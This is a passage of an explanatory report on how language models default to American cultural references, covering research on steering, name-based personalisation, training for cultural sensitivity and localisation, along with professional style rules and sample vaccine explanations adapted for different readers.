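| Cultural questions written by a model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Steering helped much less than stating the country, especially on the two sets of broader cultural questions, but it produced more varied stories. Averaged over the five languages, the similarity of Gemma's stories was 0.33 with the language alone, 0.34 with steering and 0.37 with the country stated. The model judge also rated the steered stories as less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than those with the country stated, but no readers from those cultures checked this. Steering also requires access to the model's internal state, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

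### Asking the user

A model that doesn't know where the user lives could ask. There seem to be no trials of this, but GPT-4o did something close to it in Veselovsky and colleagues' test. When the prompt didn't specify a country, it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. The researchers counted these replies as failures. For a user who wants to know when the tax year ends, "It depends on the country" is better than a wrong date, and it would be better still to ask which country the user means.

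Asking every time would be tiresome, because many questions have the same answer everywhere. To ask only when needed, the model would have to recognise when an answer depends on place, and it fails to do this when it gives an American date without comment. It could also answer first and state its assumption, as in "In the United States, the number is 911."

Asking users which country they are in corrects facts more completely than it improves examples. If a user answers "Peru", the model can give the right emergency number, but it may also start putting stereotypes, such as llamas, in its stories.

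### Guessing from a name

Many chatbots store details about their users, so they can adapt an answer without asking. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by OpenAI that the user's name was the most common single item in its chatbot's memory. A chatbot may have learned the name months earlier from a job application it helped write.

The researchers tested what models do with this information. They took 900 common first names from 30 countries, based on Facebook users, and began each conversation with "My name is" and one of the names. Then they asked for suggestions about food, clothing, rituals and traditions. A model judge recorded whether each answer leaned towards a particular culture, and it agreed with human annotators in 95% of a sample of 300 answers. Since models favour some cultures even without a name, the researchers subtracted that tendency:

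> added bias = share of answers that favour a culture when the user gives a name from it − share that favour it when the user gives no name

With Korean or Russian names, Llama's answers favoured the matching culture 40 to 50 percentage points more often than with no name. The average score across cultures rose most for clothing, from 0.071 to 0.121. But with names from Ireland, Brazil and the Philippines, some models' suggestions fitted the country less often than with no name. The paper suggests that the models had not learned strong associations with these names. The names may also be poor evidence of a person's culture, since many people in other countries share them.

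When given no name, the models drew their suggestions most often from Japan and India. This agrees with the preference for Japan that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found when models had to choose a place. The effect of names is also better evidence about examples than most trials in this field provide, because a model might use a dish or a garment to illustrate a point.

A name is weak evidence of what a user wants, though a Korean user may welcome a Korean suggestion, and Pawar and colleagues did not ask users whether they liked the answers. Suppose 100 people with Korean names ask for dinner ideas, 60 of them live in Korea, and half of those 60 feel like Korean food. A model that always suggests Korean food suits those 30 and some of the 40 who live elsewhere, such as a Korean American who misses it, but it gives everyone else the same suggestion because of their names. The guess becomes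 a stereotype when the model applies what is common in a group to each of its members, and users can't correct it unless they know the model made it.

### Several cultures in one answer

A model can include several cultures instead of choosing one. *WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2026) contains 175 questions with no single right answer, such as whether museums should return objects taken in colonial times. GPT-4o found the cultural references in each reply and sorted them into Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and "other". The score was the normalised entropy of the eight shares, which is higher when the references are spread more evenly.

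The researchers compared three setups. In the first, eight models answered with an ordinary prompt. In the second, the prompt told them to draw on many traditions and ways of knowing. In the third, several copies of GPT-4o each answered from the perspective of one culture, and another copy combined their replies into a single answer.

| Arrangement | Models | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Average of eight | 0.13 |
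| Prompt that asks for many traditions | Average of eight | 0.26 |
| One copy of the model for each culture | GPT-4o only | 0.94 |

The paper describes this as a rise in cultural inclusivity from 13% to 94%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 13% is an average across eight models, including some small ones, while the 94% comes from GPT-4o, which was among the three highest scorers under both of the simpler arrangements. The best single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.56 with only the longer prompt.

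The third arrangement was also almost bound to score highly. The test counts references to a list of cultures, and the researchers assigned each culture on that list to a separate copy of the model, then had another copy merge the results. Each culture ended up with about 14% of the references, which is what seven equal contributions would produce. This confirms that the system followed its instructions, but not that an Islamic or African reader would recognise the view in the answer. For example, the researchers instructed the Islamic copy to refer to the Quran, the Hadith and scholars such as al-Ghazali when discussing history or ethics, but a real Muslim might mention none of these when giving an opinion about museums.

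Whether a wider spread makes a better answer depends on the question. On the return of colonial objects, for example, people from the places that lost them can add points that a Western answer may leave out. But Mushtaq and colleagues did not test whether the combined answers were more accurate, clearer or more useful. They count a rise in positive sentiment, to 67.7%, as an improvement, although an answer that is positive about every tradition may omit the disagreement the user asked about.

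The wider spread could easily make an explanation worse. Someone who wants to know how vaccines work needs one comparison they can follow. Seven comparisons from seven cultures would probably include a familiar one, but the reader would have to find it among the other six. A clear answer with no cultural references, such as the one about the guards and the thief's coat, would score badly on this measure because everything in it would count as "other".

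### Training a model to respond to clues

Further training can change what a model does without a special prompt. The difficulty is to decide what it should learn. If developers train it to favour Korean drinks, it may put them into every text, and if they train it to treat all drinks alike, it may ignore a request for a Korean one. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, try to teach both behaviours at once. Their method works as follows:

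1. They take two sentences with a word missing. One contains a clue to a culture ("A representative Korean dessert drink ___") and the other does not ("Alone at home, drinking ___").
2. They choose two items that could fill both gaps. One is local, such as *sikhye*, a sweet Korean rice drink, and the other is Western, such as espresso.
3. They score each item in each sentence. Because some words are common everywhere, they subtract a share of the item's probability when there is no sentence around it. In symbols, score = log P(item, given the sentence) − α log P₀(item), where P₀ comes from the original model.
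4. In the sentence with the clue, they penalise the model when the local item doesn't score well above the Western one. The penalty is −log σ((s_local − s_Western)/τ), where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1 and τ controls how sharply the penalty changes.
5. In the sentence without a clue, they penalise any difference between the two scores, using ((s_local − s_Western)/κ)², where κ is a fixed number that sets the scale.
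6. They add a smaller penalty if the difference in the sentence without a clue moves far from where it was in the original model.
7. An algorithm reduces the total penalty by adjusting a small set of added parameters, while the original model stays as it was.

Since the same two drinks appear in both sentences, the model can't avoid the penalties by always preferring *sikhye* or always espresso, and has to use the clue.

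Lee and colleagues tested four models in ten language settings, using items and sentences that the models had not seen in this training. They measured bias with the Cultural Bias Score from CAMeL and Camellia, which is the percentage of pairs in which the Western item scores higher. In sentences with a clue, the bias score fell from an average of 43 to 24. In sentences without one, it ended at 50.2, where 50 means no preference. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on five general tests fell by less than half a percentage point.

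The gain varied widely between languages. The average for sentences with a clue fell from 40 to 17 in Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese, Hindi and Arabic. It must have fallen less, from about 46 to 31, in the other five settings (Chinese, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati).

Two methods designed to remove social stereotypes did much worse, even after the researchers adapted them to the task. One of them, BiasEdit, cut Llama's score in Korean from 47.0 to 20.8 in sentences with a clue, as intended, but also from 49.4 to 21.8 in sentences without one. The model had come to favour Korean items with or without a clue. CoCoA also drifted in that direction when the researchers removed the penalty in step 5.

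The score measures how much the clue in a sentence raises a word's probability, so the highest-scoring word is not always the one the model is most likely to write. Suppose that in the sentence about a Korean dessert drink, the log probability is −8 for espresso and −10 for *sikhye*, and that without the sentence it is −9 for espresso and −14 for *sikhye*. If α is 1, as it was in the tests, espresso scores 1 and *sikhye* scores 4, so this counts as a success. Yet the model is still about seven times as likely to write "espresso". Isolating the clue's effect is useful for research, but users see only the word the model writes.

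The target of 50 for sentences without a clue is also open to question. In Vietnamese, Llama already preferred local items in such sentences, with a score of 19.7, and CoCoA raised the score to 36.0, making Western items more competitive. Lee and colleagues regard balance as the fair outcome when nothing indicates a culture, but a reader in Hanoi might reasonably think that writing in Vietnamese already indicates one. The vaccine question contains no clue either, so a model that met this target would be as likely to choose baseball as a local sport.

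The researchers acknowledge that they treated clues as either present or absent and did not test open-ended writing. Nobody has shown that a model that chooses better words to fill gaps also chooses better examples, though this is plausible.

*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates a request into the task, explicit cultural concepts such as idioms and titles, and subtler signals such as tone and formality. Specialised parts of the model process the cultural information and combine it into an internal description of the culture involved. After drafting an answer, the system estimates which culture the draft fits and revises the draft if the estimate differs too much from that description. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on several cross-cultural tests.

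CALM could in principle detect that an answer relied on American assumptions, which a single prompt can't do. But it would revise the draft to fit its inferences about the user, which may be wrong. In the paper's main illustration, an assistant upsets a user from Varanasi, a Hindu holy city, by recommending beef. Avoiding beef is a sensible precaution there, but it means guessing the user's religion from their city, and Varanasi also has many Muslim residents.

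### Training for natural wording

Guo and colleagues used further training to make models' Chinese sound less like English. They took essays and answers that people had written in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English and back, which kept most of the meaning but left traces of English in the wording. They discarded pairs in which the two versions differed too much or hardly at all. The training then made the original versions more probable and the back-translated versions less probable.

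The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B in this way and compared their output with native writing. In answers to questions, Llama's divergence in sentence structure fell from 12.2% to as little as 9.4%, but its divergence in vocabulary fell only from 28.05% to 28.01%. In essays, Qwen's divergence in sentence structure fell from 22.7% to 21.5%. The paper calls the improvements consistent, and 15 of the 16 comparisons improved, though many only slightly. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test rose a little, so the training does not seem to have damaged the models' other abilities.

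One of the essays describes a classroom ping-pong contest. Before training, Llama ended it with a literal Chinese version of "the winner was announced", which is grammatical but stiff. After training, it wrote that the fastest pupil had won. Both versions describe the same contest, which is typical of the method because the two texts in each training pair have the same content. The model therefore learns nothing about which content to choose.

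The same technique might work for references if each pair contained a local example and an American one in equally natural language. That would require many good local examples, and Guo and colleagues had trouble finding enough native text even to improve wording. One large multilingual collection yielded only 958 usable French texts.

### Changing the names in mathematics problems

Where native text is scarce, developers often train and test models on translations from English. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (Azime, Belay and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that replaces the foreign references in such translations for 18 languages, most of them African. A model finds the personal names, organisations and currencies in an English problem, and a program picks replacements from lists that volunteers compiled. A model then writes the new version, guided by the original problem and its translation.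 If the result fails a check, for example because it mixes two currencies, the system keeps the unlocalised translation.

In the paper's Swahili example, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% interest a month. In the new version, Camari owes Julani 100 shillings. The arithmetic is unchanged, but 100 shillings is worth less than a dollar in both Kenya and Tanzania, so the problem is now about monthly interest on a tiny debt. The system deliberately leaves food and animals unchanged because replacing them often produced sentences that made little sense. The Pakistani problems that Karim and colleagues wrote, which include boxes of spinach and lentils, support that decision.

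Three annotators judged the system's versions better than those from a model that was simply asked to localise the problem and often returned the translation unchanged. The system sometimes mistook an organisation such as "Dr. Wertz's School" for a person, or replaced a school with another kind of institution. Azime and colleagues recommend it for producing extra training material but don't regard it as a replacement for human translators.

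They also tested whether training on localised problems helps models to solve them. They subtracted accuracy on the plain translations from accuracy on the localised problems, so a positive result means that local names no longer lower the model's accuracy. The table shows how many of the 17 languages had a positive result.

| Training material | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain translations | 6 | 5 |
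| Localised problems | 10 | 15 |
| All versions combined | 14 | 16 |

Most of the differences behind this apparent improvement were below two percentage points, and each language had only 250 test problems, so a difference of 0.8 points corresponds to two problems. The amount of training material also varied from language to language in the reported results. Llama's result in Hausa was +0.80 with 5,000 examples of the combined material, but −0.93 with 1,000. A model can also get a positive result by becoming worse at the plain translations. The pattern in Gemma is probably real, but the benefit is small and concerns how models solve problems, so it doesn't show that they will write better ones.

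### When removing bias removes knowledge

Some developers try to prevent stereotypes by training or instructing models not to draw conclusions about people. This may also stop the models from using cultural knowledge. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* with SOBACO, a set of 11,952 questions in Japanese, arranged in pairs that differ in one sentence.

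In one pair, Sato and Suzuki work at the same place, and the model has to say who is older or that it can't tell. In the first version, Sato is bad with computers. The right answer is that it can't tell, because any other answer relies on a stereotype about age. In the second version, Sato will reach retirement age before Suzuki, so Sato is older. In another pair, Suzuki bows deeply when Sato enters a meeting room, from which a Japanese reader would understand that Sato is senior.

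The researchers gave the questions to ten models and tried several ways of reducing bias, including a plain warning, prompts that made the model reason first, and further training. Accuracy on the cultural questions fell by up to 75%. It fell more than accuracy on a test of general common sense, and the drop tended to be larger where bias had been reduced more.

The design of the test may account for part of this. "Can't tell" is always the right answer to the questions about bias, but rarely to those about culture, so a model that responds to a warning by choosing it more often will improve on one half of the test and get worse on the other. A prompt can't erase what a model has learned, so in those trials the model must have stopped using knowledge it still had. For the reader, the result is much the same as if the knowledge had been lost. A model that has learned to assume nothing about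 people may also miss the cultural context a user gives by mentioning Diwali, rupees and a child in Class 3.

### Should everyone get the same answer?

These trials reflect a disagreement about what a good answer is. Some researchers want models to adapt to each user, while others worry more about answers that differ depending on who seems to be asking.

The best argument for adapting answers to the user's country is that no single answer suits every place. Emergency numbers, flu seasons and tax years differ, so giving everyone the same ones means defaulting to one country's. The same applies to the sources of analogies. Lee and colleagues add that treating all cultures equally in every sentence would remove associations that belong there, such as *sikhye* in a sentence about Korean drinks. A single standard answer also mostly benefits users in the country it came from.

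The best case for uniformity begins with the harm of a wrong guess, which falls on people who don't match the usual pattern, such as migrants, their children, and anyone whose name comes from one country but who lives in another. Adaptation can also change more than the examples. In Wong's test, the language of a question changed the medical advice even for patients in the same country, and Anthropic found Claude warmer in some languages than in others. Users may not notice either difference, because they see only their own answers. When everyone gets the same answer, a doctor or teacher can check it once, and users can compare what they were told.

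The arguments for adapting answers to the user and for keeping them uniform conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different parts of an answer. The argument for adapting is most convincing for facts that depend on place, where the model needs only what the user has said and does not have to guess from a name. The argument for uniformity is most convincing for judgements, such as how serious a symptom is or whether a plan has a flaw. For example, a user who says they live in Sydney should be told about the Australian flu season whichever language they write in, and the warning about when a fever becomes dangerous should be as firm as it would be for a user in Ohio.

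Examples and analogies fall between the two, and the trials offer little evidence on how to handle them. Adapting an example risks a stereotype, but the original may refer to something the reader doesn't know. Which mistake is worse depends on how much a familiar example improves understanding, and none of these studies asked readers to learn anything from the answers. If the benefit is small, a short comparison that explains what it refers to would be safer for most readers. A large benefit would justify asking users what they know about, which is a better guide to whether a cricket analogy will help them than their name or country.

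## Professional rules for writing across cultures, applied to model output

Exam translators, technical writers and web designers already have written rules about names, holidays, idioms and units. The rules differ on how to handle an unfamiliar reference. Exam translators adapt it, software companies tell their writers to leave it out, and the main accessibility standard for websites asks for a definition. Exam developers also test their choices on students, while the other rules are based mostly on editors' judgement.

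### Exams for many countries

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science so that governments can compare their school systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs it, therefore needs each question to be equally hard in every language. The 2025 tests involved more than 90 translation teams and over 120 locales, according to MultiLingual's *cApStAn joins forces with ACER and OAT to implement PISA 2025*.

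Under the OECD's *Quality Standards for PISA* (2024), question writers should avoid subjects familiar only in some regions or cultures. Since no test can be completely free of cultural references, they should also represent several cultures, for example by using questions that national teams propose. Stephen Sireci and Javier Suarez-Alvarez, who wrote the chapter on fairness, want test developers to deliberately include material from different cultures as well as screen out unsuitable material. They acknowledge that international evidence on how to do this is lacking.

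A new question goes through several stages:

1. Linguists from many language groups try to translate a draft and report any problems, so that its writers can reword it.
2. The OECD's contractors produce the question in both English and French. Translators can compare the two to see how much freedom they have, and writing the French version can expose faults in the English one.
3. Two people translate the question independently, and a third combines the best of both translations.
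4. An independent verifier compares the result with the original, sentence by sentence.
5. Students in each country answer the question in a trial before the main test.

Translators may change a detail to fit local usage, or to avoid giving some students an unfair advantage. The language company cApStAn wrote its *General Adaptation and Translation Notes* for a related test for individual schools. The notes allow local names and places, and recommend names with the same first letter and gender as the originals. A translator who changes the currency must change it everywhere, including in the pictures. A timetable in a question must also change for places where children go to school from Sunday to Thursday. Versions in the same language can also differ. Tes, a British education magazine, gives the example of a car's "trunk", which had to become a "boot" for pupils in England, Wales and Northern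 Ireland.

Even an invented setting can cause trouble. Some PISA questions take place in a fictional country called Zedland. Many participating countries asked to rename it Redland, according to cApStAn's *PISA25 MS*, a set of instructions for translation checkers. The instructions give no reason, but the countries may have objected to the letter Z because it had become a symbol of support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

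The OECD's *Annex A6. Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages?* describes how national experts review the questions while statisticians check whether each one works the same way in every country and language. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* required the trial to collect 200 responses to each question in a country's largest test language, and at least 100 in any other language that covered 5% or more of its students.

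Expert review is not enough to catch every problem. In the main PISA 2022 results, the OECD found differential item functioning in some questions, meaning that equally able groups performed differently on them. It treated these questions separately for the country and language concerned, and in rare cases dropped that group's answers. The statistics can't show whether a cultural reference, a poor translation or a difference in teaching caused the problem.

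The International Test Commission, an association of testing specialists, also expects test developers to collect data. Four of the 18 guidelines in its *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) concern confirmation, meaning evidence that an adapted test still measures what it should.

cApStAn tells exam translators to avoid footnotes and bracketed explanations of difficult words, presumably because these would help students in one country more than another. This would be a bad rule for chatbots, because an explanation doesn't have to be equally hard for everyone and a model can give each reader as much help as they need.

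### Manuals and web pages

Google's *Write for a global audience* tells people who write instructions for software developers to avoid idioms such as "ballpark figure" and "back burner". It also tells them to leave out particular holidays, sports and cultural practices unless the writers are certain that people worldwide know them. It adds that August isn't summer in the southern hemisphere, and following that rule would have prevented the wrong flu date in the vaccine answer. Microsoft's *Writing tips* also advises against idioms and culture-specific references, because they can confuse people whose first language isn't English and are hard to localise.

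Neither company cites studies for these rules. Google's *Philosophy of this style guide* describes the guide as a record of house style that "doesn't claim to be objectively correct". The experiments with wedding letters and university lectures support the companies' concern that readers will misunderstand, but did not test whether leaving out a reference works better than explaining it.

Manuals lose very little by leaving out cultural references such as baseball, since instructions for installing a database don't need them. Explanations often depend on a comparison, so the same rule could make them harder to follow. Google's exception for things that people know worldwide doesn't help much, because a writer can rarely be certain that something is known worldwide. Google also asks for diverse names in examples, which adds some variety, but the rest of the example can still be American.

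The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for websites, lets writers use idioms, jargon and other words with a special sense if they give readers a way to find the meaning, such as a link to a glossary. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.1.3 Unusual Words (Level AAA)* justifies this rule mainly by the needs of people with cognitive, language and learning disabilities. It cites no studies and does not mention foreign readers among those who benefit, although definitions would help them too.

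Level AAA is the strictest of the W3C's three levels. New Zealand strongly recommends the criterion for government websites but doesn't require it. The NZ Government's *Clarify difficult or confusing words* explains that Level AAA rules are often harder to test reliably because they depend more on opinion. It also advises writers to avoid idioms where possible and define the ones they keep.

Mozilla's *How to write for a global audience* says that a writer who wants to keep a joke should add a note explaining its purpose, so that a translator can write a different joke that serves the same purpose. This would also work for analogies. With a note explaining that spring training stands for harmless practice before the real thing, an editor could replace the baseball reference without losing the point.

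### Rules for AI models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) says it covers default behaviour on honesty, factuality, personality, style "and much more". That list is too general to show whether the Model Spec has specific rules about idioms, units or examples, though a rule about idioms would fit under style.

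A useful rule would be more specific than "write clearly", because "spring training" is already clear to many Americans. It would cover conversations in which nothing indicates a country. For example, it could require the model to name the country whenever it gives a date, price or law that applies only there. Guo and Wolfe describe tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, and a rule this specific would be easy to test in the same way.

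### Three versions of the vaccine answer

An editor could localise the baseball answer about vaccines, make it general or add explanations to it.

Suppose that the user, Mia, has said that she lives in Melbourne and supports an Australian football club. A localised answer could be:

> Mia, a vaccine is like preseason for your immune system. Before the footy season, your club plays practice matches that don't count, and the players learn what to expect. A vaccine does the same job with a harmless piece of the virus, so your body is ready when the real one turns up. Flu season in Melbourne usually starts around June, so it's best to get your jab in April or May. It's free for some people, including pregnant women and anyone 65 or over. Otherwise, it costs about $25 at a pharmacy. A sore arm is normal, but call your GP if your temperature goes above 38.3 degrees.

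This is the right version for Mia because she supplied the details herself. It keeps the original's liveliness and gives her a date she can use. But it would suit few other people. Even in Sydney, many sports fans follow rugby league instead. The answer also contains more local facts that could be wrong or go out of date, such as the price and the groups who get the vaccine free. The converted temperature looks oddly precise, but rounding it to 38, as an editor might want to, would change the medical advice.

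If the reader could be anyone, the answer can describe the source of its analogy:

> Some schools ring the fire bell when there is no fire. Everyone practises leaving the building, so that they can do it quickly if a fire ever starts. A vaccine gives your body similar practice. It contains a harmless piece of a virus, and your body learns to recognise and fight that virus. A flu vaccine doesn't protect you against measles, just as practising for a fire doesn't prepare a school for a flood. In many countries flu spreads mostly in winter, but in the tropics it can spread at any time of year. A local clinic can tell you when to get the vaccine and what it costs. A sore arm is normal, but a temperature above 38.3 °C (101 °F) is a reason to contact a doctor or nurse.

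This version suits a leaflet for many countries, or a conversation in which the user hasn't indicated where they live. Readers who have never taken part in a fire drill can still follow it, though the description of the drill takes longer to read than "spring training". Its main weakness is that it gives no date or price, so the reader has to ask someone else. A chatbot could avoid this by asking which country the user lives in.

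The third option is to keep the original references and explain them:

> A vaccine is like spring training (the practice games that American baseball teams play before their season) for your immune system. The games don't count, but the players learn what to expect. A vaccine trains your immune system with a harmless piece of the virus, so your body won't be caught off base (unprepared) when the real virus shows up. In the United States, flu season starts around Thanksgiving (the fourth Thursday in November), so it's best to get your shot a few weeks before. Most American health insurance plans cover it. Without insurance, a drugstore (a shop that sells medicines) will charge you about 50 US dollars. A sore arm is normal, but a fever over 101 degrees Fahrenheit (38.3 degrees Celsius) is a reason to call your doctor.

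This answer would suit a newcomer to Ohio, who will hear these expressions again, or an editor who has to reproduce the original wording. But its five bracketed explanations make it slow to read, and they can't correct advice that doesn't apply to the reader. Someone in Sydney would learn when Thanksgiving is, but November would still be the wrong time of year for their flu shot. They could at least tell from the words "In the United States" that the advice might not apply to them.

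### When baseball should stay

Sometimes the user is asking about the unfamiliar reference itself. Suppose someone in Lagos asks why Americans call certain laws "three-strikes laws". These laws give much longer prison sentences for a third serious crime, and the name comes from baseball, in which a batter with three strikes is out. The model can't explain the name without mentioning baseball, and substituting cricket would be wrong because cricket has no such rule.

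The model should keep baseball here and explain what a strike is, for example by saying that a batter gets one by swinging at the ball and missing. Google's *About this guide* allows writers to make such exceptions to the rules when doing so makes the text clearer for their readers. The same applies to a question about Diwali or Grain Rain, even if few readers elsewhere know them.

### Checking a large set of answers

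A developer could check a large set of answers as follows:

1. Collect answers to ordinary questions and record the country that each culture-bound reference comes from. Exclude references that the question called for, such as baseball in the answer about three-strikes laws.
2. Count the references, the American share and the number of different references.
3. Ask people from each country to check the references to it.
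4. Ask readers in several countries a question that they can answer only if they understood the explanation.

In a hypothetical set of 40 answers, 60 of the 80 culture-bound references are American. The developer tries two fixes.

| | Original | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All references | 80 | 8 | 76 |
| American references | 60 | 2 | 19 |
| References to other countries | 20 | 6 | 57 |
| American share | 75% | 25% | 25% |
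| References per answer | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The two fixes score equally well on the American share of references, but Fix A did so by deleting 90% of the references, including most of those to other countries, which flattened the text. Fix B kept nearly as many references as the original and drew 57 of them from twelve countries besides the United States.

Normalised entropy would not reveal the deletion. If Fix A's six other references come from six different countries, the calculation is:

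> Fix A: H = 0.25 × 2 + 6 × 0.125 × 3 = 2.75 bits
>
> Normalised entropy = 2.75 / log₂ 7 = 0.98

For Fix B, with the 57 references divided as evenly as possible among the twelve countries, the entropy is 3.495 bits out of a maximum of log₂ 13, or 3.700. The normalised score is 0.94, slightly worse than Fix A's, so the developer also needs the total number.

A varied list of countries can also hide repetition. If all five Indian references in Fix B are to Diwali, Indian readers will see the same festival every time. The developer would notice this by counting distinct references as well as countries.

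These counts don't measure whether a reference is correct. Suppose local readers reject nine of Fix B's 57 references, including prices in the wrong currency and an egg hunt at Eid, and find no mistakes in Fix A's six. The counts include all nine rejected references as successful adaptations. Fix A's clean result is weak evidence of accuracy, because a sample of six would contain no mistakes about a third of the time even if Fix A had Fix B's 16% error rate.

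Local readers may also approve a comparison that misleads people. Suppose Fix B produces an explanation for readers in Ghana that compares a vaccine to a mosquito net. A Ghanaian reviewer has no reason to object, because mosquito nets are common there. But when the developer asks other readers whether the vaccine stops the virus from entering the body, many say yes, because a net keeps mosquitoes out. The vaccine actually prepares the body to fight the virus after it gets in. These readers might well have called the explanation clear, so asking their opinion would not have exposed the problem.

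A comprehension question can miss errors in details it doesn't cover. If a text gives the wrong month for flu shots in the readers' region, they can correctly answer a question about how the vaccine works and still go for their shot at the wrong time. A local reader who reviews the text would be much more likely to notice the mistake.

Testing comprehension also takes a lot of people. In PISA's trials, 200 people answer each question. If that many people read each version and about three-quarters answer correctly, a difference of less than about eight percentage points could be due to chance. No developer could test every answer a chatbot gives this way, so it would be more practical to test the comparisons a model uses most often, such as its usual analogy for vaccines.
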